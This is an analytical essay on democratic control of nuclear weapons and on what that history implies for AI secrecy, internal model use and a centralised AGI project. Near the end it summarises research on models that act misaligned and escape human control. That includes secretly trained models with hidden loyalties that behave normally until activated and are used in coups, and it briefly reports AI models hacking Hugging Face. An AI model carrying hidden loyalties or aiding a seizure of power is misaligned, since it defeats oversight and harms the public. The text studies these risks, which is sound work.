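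In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Scott Peters (2026), a Democratic congressman, argues for his own, milder bill. It would only require the defence secretary to certify that an order for a first strike is valid and legal, with an exception for launching on warning of an attack. Peters concedes his critics' point that speed and restraint are in tension. The certification requirement might stop a rash order given in the middle of the night, but it would do less against a determined president, who chooses the defence secretary and can dismiss him. Peters also mentions a third proposal, by Representative Dina Titus.

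None of this has made much progress. By May 2026 the Markey-Lieu bill had not advanced since its introduction on 22 January 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). The war with Iran made the subject urgent, but a new law remained unlikely. On 7 April the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene after President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Goldsmith wrote that reform by statute was "not on the table" and asked only that Congress press the White House harder about its plans. On 1 November more than 200 organisations were still urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026).

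### Scarry's thermonuclear monarchy

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are inherently undemocratic, whatever the launch rules. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill a very large number. Killing that many people with rifles would require the cooperation of many soldiers.

In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, Scarry finds two checks on war in the American Constitution. Congress must declare war, and the population must be willing to fight it. Her examples of the second check include the 250,000 Confederate soldiers who deserted in the Civil War and Winston Churchill's complaint, after the First World War, that his soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. A nuclear launch needs neither Congress nor an army, so Scarry says both checks are gone.

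She adds that citizens don't know when they have been in danger. She counts nine occasions, apart from Vietnam, on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to using them. The public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later. Among other remedies, she proposes that presidents report every year how often they considered a nuclear option. That is a good idea, but it is hard to reconcile with her view that a country must choose between the weapons and its social contract, since a president could make such a report and keep the whole arsenal.

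*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, found this either/or too simple. Political communities made room for emergency rule long before the bomb; the Roman Republic, for example, allowed a temporary dictator. The review also says Scarry gives little credit to the scientists and officials who have worked for arms control since 1946. By the time it was published, the nuclear powers had cut their stocks from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000. The review also questions her claim that the right to bear arms gives every citizen a share in authority over the arsenal, on the grounds that the founders had rifles and cannon in mind.

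The point about warhead numbers doesn't refute her argument, because one person can order the use of 10,000 warheads as easily as 60,000. The reviewer's point about speed is stronger. Presidents have only minutes to decide because land-based missiles are vulnerable and kept on high alert. If the United States took them off alert, a president would have hours or days to consult others, and its submarines could still retaliate. At least part of the haste that excludes Congress therefore results from a choice about how to deploy missiles.

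### From retaliation to one person

Van Buuren borrows Scarry's image and calls one-person command the "nuclear monarchy". Its usual defence is that a country must be able to retaliate, that it must do so within minutes, and that only one person can decide so fast. She grants that nuclear deterrence works, then asks whether each of these steps is necessary.

Retaliation can't stop missiles already in the air, so it can reduce the damage only by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. This helps only if there is still a country to save. According to a 1954 estimate, ten warheads of ten megatons each would effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about fifteen would do the same to France. For countries of that size, retaliation after a large attack would save almost nobody.

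The threat of retaliation may still prevent an attack. But nobody knows how certain retaliation has to be, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, and the evidence consists largely of wars that did not happen. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Kenneth Waltz thought that even an uncertain threat could deter. According to the theory of "existential deterrence", an arsenal deters simply by existing. Governments that face annihilation are nevertheless tempted to assume the worst and prepare to make retaliation certain.

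Even if retaliation is certain, it need not be immediate. Submarines and mobile launchers should survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate weeks or months later. The people who can order retaliation are more vulnerable, since one strike on the capital could kill the leader and most of the possible successors. India accepts this risk and plans to absorb the attack, rebuild its leadership and then retaliate. In principle, this leaves time for more people to join the decision. But a devastated country may fail to form a government, or may be invaded before it does.

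A country that wants to guarantee retaliation could instead give launch authority in advance to officers who are likely to survive an attack. Nobody would have to hurry, but unelected people would be deciding on nuclear war. To avoid this, democracies want an elected leader to give the order, and that leader must give it before the missiles land. Van Buuren calls this a paradox because the decision has to be quick in order to be democratic, but a quick decision can involve only one person, which makes it undemocratic.

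Prior agreement may solve this problem. A legislature could openly decide who inherits the authority, on what conditions, and what happens to an officer who violates them. That would be ordinary delegation. The present arrangements fall short because the British letters are secret and the provincial is anonymous, so the public can't judge either the instructions or the person.

The argument from speed doesn't apply to a first strike, since no missile is on its way. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Some cases, such as imminent defeat in a conventional war, would allow less time, but still far more than a few minutes. In that time, a president could consult a small group of discreet legislators or judges without warning the enemy. The weapons therefore do not require the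 sole authority over first use that the law gives an American president. The Markey-Lieu bill addresses this authority.

### What voters are allowed to know

One-person command is harder to defend because voters can't easily choose a leader based on the candidates' views on nuclear war. To deter an enemy who can reply in kind, a leader has to appear willing to use nuclear weapons, even though using them would rarely be rational. Candidates who would never launch have to appear willing too, so it is hard for voters to tell them from those who would.

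Suppose most citizens want to keep nuclear weapons as a threat but never use them. They weaken the threat if they say so openly, but if they stay silent they may elect someone who would carry it out. Van Buuren therefore argues that a vote for a candidate who promises to be firm is not consent to nuclear war. Existential deterrence, the idea that the mere existence of the weapons deters attack, would allow an honest debate, but she doubts that people could be comfortable with it. They would have to trust the arsenal to deter others while believing that their own government would never use it.

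Secrecy also makes it hard to judge leaders afterwards. To stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, the United States declared all information about how to build one "born secret", meaning that it was secret from the moment it existed, even if somebody worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based largely on public material. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

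The secrecy policy didn't stop nuclear science from spreading, but it helped make other subjects secret too. American officials denied accidents and distorted the record of them to seem infallible. They also greatly understated the cost of the arsenal. India hides even the costs of its civilian nuclear energy programmes. Secrecy made it easier for nuclear tests to poison thousands of civilians in French Polynesia, as van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

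American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to reach the public. At that rate, a document from 1969 would come out in 2026, fourteen presidential elections later. By then, nearly everyone responsible for it would be dead or long retired, and it would be too late for voters to hold them accountable.

Some nuclear secrets are justified, because people can judge a government without knowing where its submarines are or how to build a warhead. Van Buuren accepts a strong case for secrecy, provided that the information eventually comes out and that people can meanwhile debate what sort of thing the state is hiding. But no one can say how much secrecy is enough to keep an enemy deterred or ignorant. The executive officials who decide what to classify can therefore always claim that a little more is necessary when they want to avoid embarrassment.

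### Which limits come from the weapons

Other limits on democratic control would remain under any nuclear strategy. Citizens can obstruct a conventional war after it has begun because it needs soldiers, factory workers and public morale, but a nuclear war needs only a handful of people and may be over before anyone else hears of it. If the other side has nuclear weapons too, the war may destroy the courts, parliaments and voters who would judge the people who started it. A country that lost most of its people could not restore its democracy the way countries have after foreign occupation.

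Most of the people who would suffer in a nuclear war have no vote on it. Even if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say. People in countries that rely on an ally's nuclear protection have hardly any more say. In the 1980s the Netherlands had its biggest protests ever against nuclear weapons, but new weapons secretly replaced the old ones on Dutch soil.

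| Limit on democratic control | Where it comes from | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| One person orders a launch | A strategy of fast, certain retaliation | Delayed retaliation, or a wider group for first strikes |
| Voters can't learn what leaders intend | The belief that a threat needs a show of willingness | Reliance on existential deterrence |
| Costs, accidents and past decisions stay secret | Doubt about what might help an enemy | Secrecy for specific technical details only |
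| Nobody can reverse a launch | Speed, and the few people needed | Disarmament |
| No one may survive to hold leaders to account | Destructiveness | Disarmament |
| People abroad have no vote | Worldwide effects | Disarmament, or a world government |

Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy but that states could make their nuclear policy much more democratic. Her second claim is better supported than her first. Her argument about people abroad would also apply to a country's interest rates and coal plants, which affect foreigners who can't vote there. A narrower version of the argument gives a say to everyone a state coerces, and nuclear threats do coerce people all over the world. But any navy that can blockade a distant port also coerces people abroad, so by this standard few powerful states have ever been democratic about defence.

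Her argument from destructiveness is harder to answer. A public can consent beforehand to keeping an arsenal, and Congress does so whenever it funds one. For three decades Congress also oversaw the weapons through a strong Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. But a public that agrees to own the weapons hasn't agreed to their use on a particular day, and after they are used it may be too late to object. Citizens could still decide to give the weapons up, as Winner's remark about intractable technologies implies. Until they do, they depend on one person's judgment about whether to use them.

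### Whether the bomb changed the rest of government

Winner warned that democracies had to keep the bomb's chain of command from shaping public life. The historian Garry Wills thought the United States had failed to do so. In *Bomb Power* (2010), he traced the modern presidency to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb with secret funding and hardly any oversight by Congress. After the war, the president kept sole control of the weapon and the state of emergency continued. Wills argued that the secrecy, intelligence agencies and undeclared wars of later decades grew from this, and that Americans came to treat the president as their own commander as well as the army's.

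Nuclear secrecy did spread well beyond nuclear matters. Similarly broad secrecy developed in Britain, France and even Sweden, which had a weapons programme but never built a bomb. The Swedish case suggests that trying to build one can be enough to produce such secrecy. Scarry adds that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons, and she thinks losing that responsibility "infantilized" it.

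It is harder to show that the bomb was the cause. The United States also acquired a global rival, a large permanent army and bases on several continents at about the same time, and any of these might have strengthened the presidency. In Executive Functions, Goldsmith blames presidents who reached for more power and a Congress that authorised it or acquiesced. The Iran war fits his account. In June 2026 both chambers passed a resolution to rein in the president on Iran, the first time such a measure had got that far, but CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) describes it as symbolic. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the Senate has also defeated a House resolution by 51 votes to 48, largely along party lines. Congress had months to debate this war, and party loyalty, not missile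 flight times, held it back.

In 1941 Harold Lasswell warned of the "garrison state", a country under permanent threat in which specialists in violence run the government and direct the economy. *Why Didn't the United States Become a Garrison State?* (1992), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, explains why forty years of Cold War did not produce one. Americans distrusted central power, and their divided system of government gave opponents of high taxes, conscription and industrial planning many chances to block them. Congress refused, for example, to adopt President Truman's plan for universal military training. US governments therefore looked for a strategy that needed less money and fewer soldiers, and chose nuclear deterrence, with private companies making most of the arms.

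On this account, the bomb helped keep the rest of society free because a country that relied on it had less need to mobilise everybody. Wills wrote about secrecy and presidential power, and Friedberg about taxes, conscription and control of industry. Both can be right, because a state can become more secretive at the top while interfering little in most people's lives.

The United States escaped the garrison state, as Friedberg welcomes, partly by adopting a form of defence that didn't need its people's cooperation. But Scarry objects to this lack of need, because citizens whom the state doesn't have to draft have no chance to refuse to fight.

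### How AI differs

Nuclear history is useful for AI mainly as a warning about how necessary secrets and powers lead to unnecessary ones. The arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons would not work well for AI, because AI differs from the bomb in at least four ways that affect who can control it.

Hardly anyone has handled a nuclear warhead, so the public has to take the word of those who have. AI is in everyday use, so millions of people have some experience of what the models do, and outside researchers can test any model that a company releases. This makes it harder for a few insiders to claim that only they understand the subject. But widespread use also makes control more intrusive, because the authority that Winner hoped to keep inside the organisation would extend into private life. Guarding a missile base restricts the people who work there, whereas watching for misuse of a popular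 AI model means monitoring ordinary people's conversations.

In the nuclear democracies an elected politician gives the order to launch, which van Buuren counts as a minimal form of representation. Private companies build AI, and nobody elected their executives, so a company's decision to release a dangerous model may lack even this minimal representation. But a company can't classify its own documents under national security law. Legislatures can regulate it and courts can demand its records, which they have usually not managed to do with a nuclear command.

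A stolen nuclear warhead is a single weapon, and its owners can discover that it is missing. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them, leaving the original in place, and then run as many copies as the available computers allow. It is therefore harder to guarantee that AI will never be used without authorization than to guarantee the same for nuclear weapons, and there is a good case for keeping the weights strictly secret. That case doesn't extend to accident reports or test results, which can't be used to run the model.

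The "always" requirement, however, matters much less for AI. A developer does not need to convince an enemy that its model will run at a moment's notice, unless a state has made the model part of its defences. The means of shutting the model down must always work. A mistaken shutdown could be expensive, and dangerous if hospitals or power grids depended on the model, but it could usually be reversed, whereas a launched missile cannot be recalled. A democracy can therefore let an official stop a model quickly under much looser conditions than it should set for starting a nuclear war.

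AI can do harm quickly or slowly. A model that attacks computer networks might cause a disaster in minutes or hours, as nuclear weapons could. Other harms could take years, as when a government comes to rely on systems that it can no longer check or replace. Slow harm leaves time for elections, inquiries and changes of policy, which a nuclear war would not. But it is harder to notice than a nuclear explosion, because a country could lose control of its AI gradually, without any single event that gave voters reason to object.

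## Which facts about powerful AI must stay secret

Nuclear secrecy began with the design of the bomb and spread to accidents and costs. To keep this from happening with AI, the public needs a way to tell dangerous facts from embarrassing ones. It can ask what a hostile person could do with a given fact. For example, someone who learns that a company lost control of a model for six hours can demand an explanation but can't use that fact to hurt people.

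| Fact | What a hostile reader could do with it | Who needs it for democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without its safeguards | Outside testers need access to the model; the public needs to know how well the developer guards it |
| Training insights (methods that make models cheaper or more capable) | Build a similar model sooner | Outside testers; the public needs to know what behaviour the developer trains into the model |
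| Details of dangerous capabilities | Copy a method of attack | Officials and vetted testers; the public needs the overall finding |
| Unpatched weaknesses in other people's systems | Break in before the owners make repairs | Whoever can make the repair; users need to know what to stop using |
| Incidents | Very little, once the developer removes technical details | Everyone |
| Risk estimates | Very little | Everyone, before the decision to build or release |
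| Internal use of unreleased models | Choose a target for theft | Legislators and regulators in detail, the public in outline |
| Costs | Guess at a rival's plans | Taxpayers, legislators and investors |

There are good safety reasons to hide model weights, training insights, dangerous details and unpatched weaknesses, but hardly any to hide incidents, risk estimates, internal use or costs.

A document may contain both facts that must stay secret and facts that can be published, but a developer can usually separate them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The public learned the rating without attackers getting the capability. In August, OpenAI published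 a report on its models' hack of Hugging Face and admitted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that it could have reacted sooner. People can judge the company on that admission without learning how to repeat the hack.

Training insights are the hardest to classify. Companies would keep them from competitors even if they were harmless, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason for the secrecy. Some insights also make models safer, and everyone benefits if rivals copy those.

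### When a secret can be democratic

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that some policies the public wants will work only if their details stay secret, yet the public can't control a policy it can't see. He argued that officials may hide the details if the public knows they are hiding something of that kind and can debate whether they should. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok had taken a similar view of official deception, accepting it only where the public could openly debate the practice and consent to it in advance.

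Their work suggests a two-part test. The public must be able to debate and approve the rules for keeping the secret, and the secret must eventually end so that people can check whether officials obeyed those rules. Unmarked police cars pass this test because drivers know the police use them, a legislature could ban them, and a driver caught speeding soon learns which car was the police car.

Officials may be tempted to skip the debate and assume that the public would approve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's version of the publicity test could allow this, because it applies to the principle behind an act and not to the act itself. But if officials only imagine the public's approval, voters get no information they can use to judge the decision.

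Model weights easily pass the first part of the test, because a legislature can debate how strictly companies must guard them without seeing them. The second part is harder. Weights become safe to publish only when equally capable models are freely available or society has built defences, and nobody can predict when that will be. Regular review by someone outside the company would be a reasonable substitute for a fixed date. Training insights tend to stop being secret as rivals discover them, and most of the danger in disclosing a weakness ends once people have fixed it.

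A recipe for a new pathogen may have to stay secret for as long as people can catch the disease, so it fails the second part of the test. The test should allow an exception here. Secrets should end so that the public can discover misconduct, and people can later judge how officials handled the recipe without reading it.

Risk estimates should not be kept secret. Suppose a company believes that its next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The public can't decide whether to accept that risk without knowing the estimate, and publishing it afterwards may be too late. The estimate may well be wrong, which is another reason to let outsiders examine it. Incidents and internal use should not be hidden either, because people would not know there was anything to debate. A company might have commercial reasons for hiding costs, but these are not safety reasons, and they are weak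 where taxpayers are paying.

Publication alone won't be enough. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* argues that compulsory disclosure rarely achieves what its supporters promise, and proposes adversarial practices to check unjustified secrecy. A long technical report on a model's risks is of little use to voters unless someone with no stake in the company can interpret and challenge it.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

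Encryption protects data such as bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in practice. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

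The public first heard of the discoveries from the government. On 2 December the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had few facts to help them judge how worried to be.

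In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use and posed no immediate threat. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". British citizens therefore couldn't get answers to those questions from their own officials, even though the questions concerned a danger to their communications.

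The companies and agencies withheld the methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They had a strong reason to withhold the methods, because an attacker could use them.

It is harder to decide whether the names of the weak algorithms should stay secret. An attacker who knows which algorithm is weak knows where to point an AI model, but a hospital or a small software company needs the name to decide what to replace first. The secret also began to leak almost at once. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of web encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance and suspected an attack on the common 256-bit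 elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, then heard from a source he trusted that one of those curves was broken. Foreign intelligence services can read these posts too. The clues may be wrong, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. An organisation without its own cryptographers had no good way to choose between these accounts.

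The companies' reason for hiding the dates is much weaker. A date doesn't help anyone break a code, though rivals might learn something from it about how fast the models are improving. It would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on a new signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. The company explained that neither attack affected any system in use.

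The NSA now wants more control over such research, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026). Unnamed sources said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused research at its request. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work, which recalls the "born secret" rules for nuclear physics. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) notes that by 8 December the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

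Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". An elected government has a better claim to decide this than a company. But the NSA reportedly showed its draft rules to the companies, not to the public, and neither the NSA nor the companies have announced when the secrecy will end. The arrangement fails Thompson and Bok's test on both counts. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Its job is both to protect American communications and to break into foreign ones, and a weakness that few people know about is useful for spying.

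A time-limited embargo could have passed. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. That would be too short here. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A longer version might work like this:

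1. The discoverers tell the NSA, the civilian standards agency NIST and a small group of independent cryptographers, who check the result.
2. Within a few weeks, NIST names the algorithms people should stop using, says how urgent the change is and announces when the method will come out.
3. On that date, perhaps a year later, the discoverers publish the method. A court or a congressional committee can extend the embargo for a fixed time, but must explain why in public.
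4. The embargo ends early if somebody else publishes the weakness or starts to exploit it.
5. The government then releases the dates and its correspondence with the companies, so that the public can see how officials used the delay.

The second step would give attackers a hint, which is a real drawback. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Someone sending a message that must stay private for ten years needs to know now which encryption to avoid, because an upgrade next year won't protect messages that adversaries have already collected.

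An embargo also loses value over time. If rivals have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the weakness, it has about a 74 per cent chance of staying secret for six months (0.95⁶) but only a 29 per cent chance of staying secret for two years (0.95²⁴). Soghoian doubts that any such secret will last, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

Secrecy has sometimes worked for longer than that. In the 1970s IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Academics published it independently only around 1990. But those academics had no AI to help them. IBM had also designed its own cipher to resist the attack, whereas the vulnerable systems in 2026 were already in use all over the world.

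### Models that only their makers use

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released the models that found these weaknesses. The public learned what the models could do only because the companies and the government decided to disclose it.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and found almost no rules for that period. They warned that a company might use a misaligned model for AI research, and that people could gradually lose control as the model helped build its successors. A company might also quietly gain so much capability that neither competitors nor the state could check its power.

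These scenarios are hypothetical, but the second is a problem for democracy even if the model behaves perfectly, because legislators who judge AI by the products they can buy may be regulating outdated technology. Stix and colleagues pointed out that in other industries authorities supervise dangerous materials, such as pathogens, long before anyone sells a product. They recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict who may use a model and for what, share selected information with governments, and plan with them for emergencies.

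A company could keep an unreleased model's weights and training methods secret while reporting that the model exists, what kinds of work it does, how much of the company's AI research it carries out without close supervision, and what its safety tests found. Rivals might learn from these reports which company to steal from, so the most specific figures could go only to a regulator or to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's).

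California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require some of this disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has the most extensive requirements on internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use for that office, normally every three months.

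The law treats secrets much as Thompson had in mind. A developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore at least know that a secret exists and can dispute the reason for it.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But its main duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so most of these duties may not apply to a model that the company keeps in-house.

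Under all these laws, officials learn much more than voters do. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and will publish only an annual summary with identifying details removed. Elected legislators openly debated that rule, so it passes the first part of the test. It does less well on the second part, because it sets no date for releasing the individual reports. A legislature could fix this by requiring each report to be published after, say, two years, without any details that would still help an attacker.

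### Whether tighter secrecy would work

Some people would keep much more secret than these laws do. A thief needs only hours to copy a model that cost billions to train, and can then remove its safeguards. Some estimates mentioned by Reuters' sources put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, so even a modest leak could erase the lead. Facts that look harmless can also reveal more when combined. Even a single report that an unreleased model has found flaws in encryption would show a rival state that this is possible, which may save it months of doubt.

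The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that strict secrecy would achieve less than its supporters hope. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who described how Soviet spies got past the project's security. Ord expects that even AI projects guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak key ideas at a similar rate and that rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because secrecy wouldn't give them enough time.

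Stopping publication can itself reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A rival could learn just as much if AI companies suddenly stopped publishing cryptography papers.

Ord's evidence is about ideas, however, which a spy can memorize. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, and a company can limit how much data leaves its building. It is therefore reasonable to guard weights very strictly while expecting training insights to leak.

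Secrecy can also do harm even when the secrets are kept. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), cited in the same review, studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and argued that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949. His estimate was based partly on secret information about the world's uranium, and few people were allowed to see that information and challenge him.

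Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan failed, along with Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. More openness might not have saved it, but their point about deliberation holds either way. If only a handful of people are allowed to see the evidence about a dangerous model, they are likely to make mistakes that others would have caught.

The United States government accepted some risk to allow public debate even in 1945. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, which explained the physics of the bomb and the history of the project but left out the most sensitive engineering. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote it, wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about the new weapon. The Soviet Union translated the report and printed 30,000 copies.

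## Whether safety calls for a single development project

Secrets would be easier to keep if fewer organisations held them. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The commission wanted the US to build AGI before China, but the idea also appeals to some people who worry more about accidents than about China. They favour a single project, in which one organisation, usually under a government, develops all of the most capable AI in a country or alliance.

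### The case for one project

Competing developers have a reason to skip tests, because a company that stops to investigate a strange result may lose its customers to one that doesn't. A single project has no domestic rival. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that such a project could adopt one list of test results that would halt all work, without the risk that the least careful company would carry on and take the lead.

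Five developers also give a thief five security systems to attack and five sets of employees to bribe. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. A government could more easily protect one organisation than five.

Another reason for a single project is that even careful developers cannot be sure beforehand that a new model will obey them. If one uncontrollable system is enough to cause a disaster, every extra organisation that builds these models adds another chance of disaster.

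Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, weighed most of these reasons in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found them weaker than they look. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and finding faults in each other's models. A single project would have fewer security systems, but if it grew large enough it could have as many staff and buildings as several companies combined. Forethought expects a single project's model weights to be harder to steal but thinks that thieves would try harder because the project would be a more tempting target, and it can't say which effect is larger. The government could also protect several companies, or force them to protect themselves.

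The effect on China is just as uncertain. If the United States pooled its AI chips, it might get further ahead and could use the extra time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. Any American lead may also be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

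*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. If so, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes, and a single project gives it a single target. The paper models the choice as a game between two states. Each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same (10 points rather than 2), and to race if it doesn't (1 rather than 0).

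This result depends heavily on scoring a lone victory at 2. A government confident of winning safely would score it far higher, and trust would not be enough. But the model shows how a national project can create the danger that justifies it, because a state that starts one gives its rival a good reason to stop trusting it.

### How a state-run project would work

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise development. Centralising might not require a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. The government could use the Act to take most of the computing power, which would in effect end the training of frontier models everywhere else without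 nationalising any company. Experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Most of the proposed safeguards are ways of stopping the project. Any technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop work. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which sends the president intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

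A civilian board of technical experts would oversee the technicians, with binding powers granted by Congress. The closest model for its membership is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The AI project could not overrule its board, whereas the energy department can reject the nuclear board's advice. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it access to new systems, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the step was safe. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, and an inspector general could audit the project and report to Congress.

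This is ordinary delegation, because the legislature would create the board, define its powers and be able to change them. In this respect, citizens might have more control over a state project than over today's private developers, whose executives they can't vote out.

But the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, and the government would decide how to use it. If a model passed every test and obeyed perfectly, and the president ordered it to help him stay in office after losing an election, the board would have no say. Nuclear command has the same gap. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have a plan for an internal power grab, but the report leaves out the wider danger of concentrated power, which is the main objection to having such a project at all.

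### When a ruler no longer needs people

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote down martial law within hours. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Scarry complained that nuclear weapons let a leader fight a war without an army that could refuse. Very powerful AI might remove this check from the rest of government. A ruler whose machines could fight, police the streets and run the ministries would not need soldiers or officials, and might soon ignore voters too.

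*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three routes to such a seizure. First, AI that replaces soldiers and officials might obey whoever is at the top. Second, someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to them but behave normally until they needed it. Because developers use current models to build the next ones, that model could pass its loyalty on. Third, a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack their opponents or design weapons.

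The report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts search the models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that developers tighten internal security so that no insider can tamper with a model unnoticed. Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest AI, so that the people meant to check a government aren't badly outmatched by it. Armies should buy their AI from more than one supplier.

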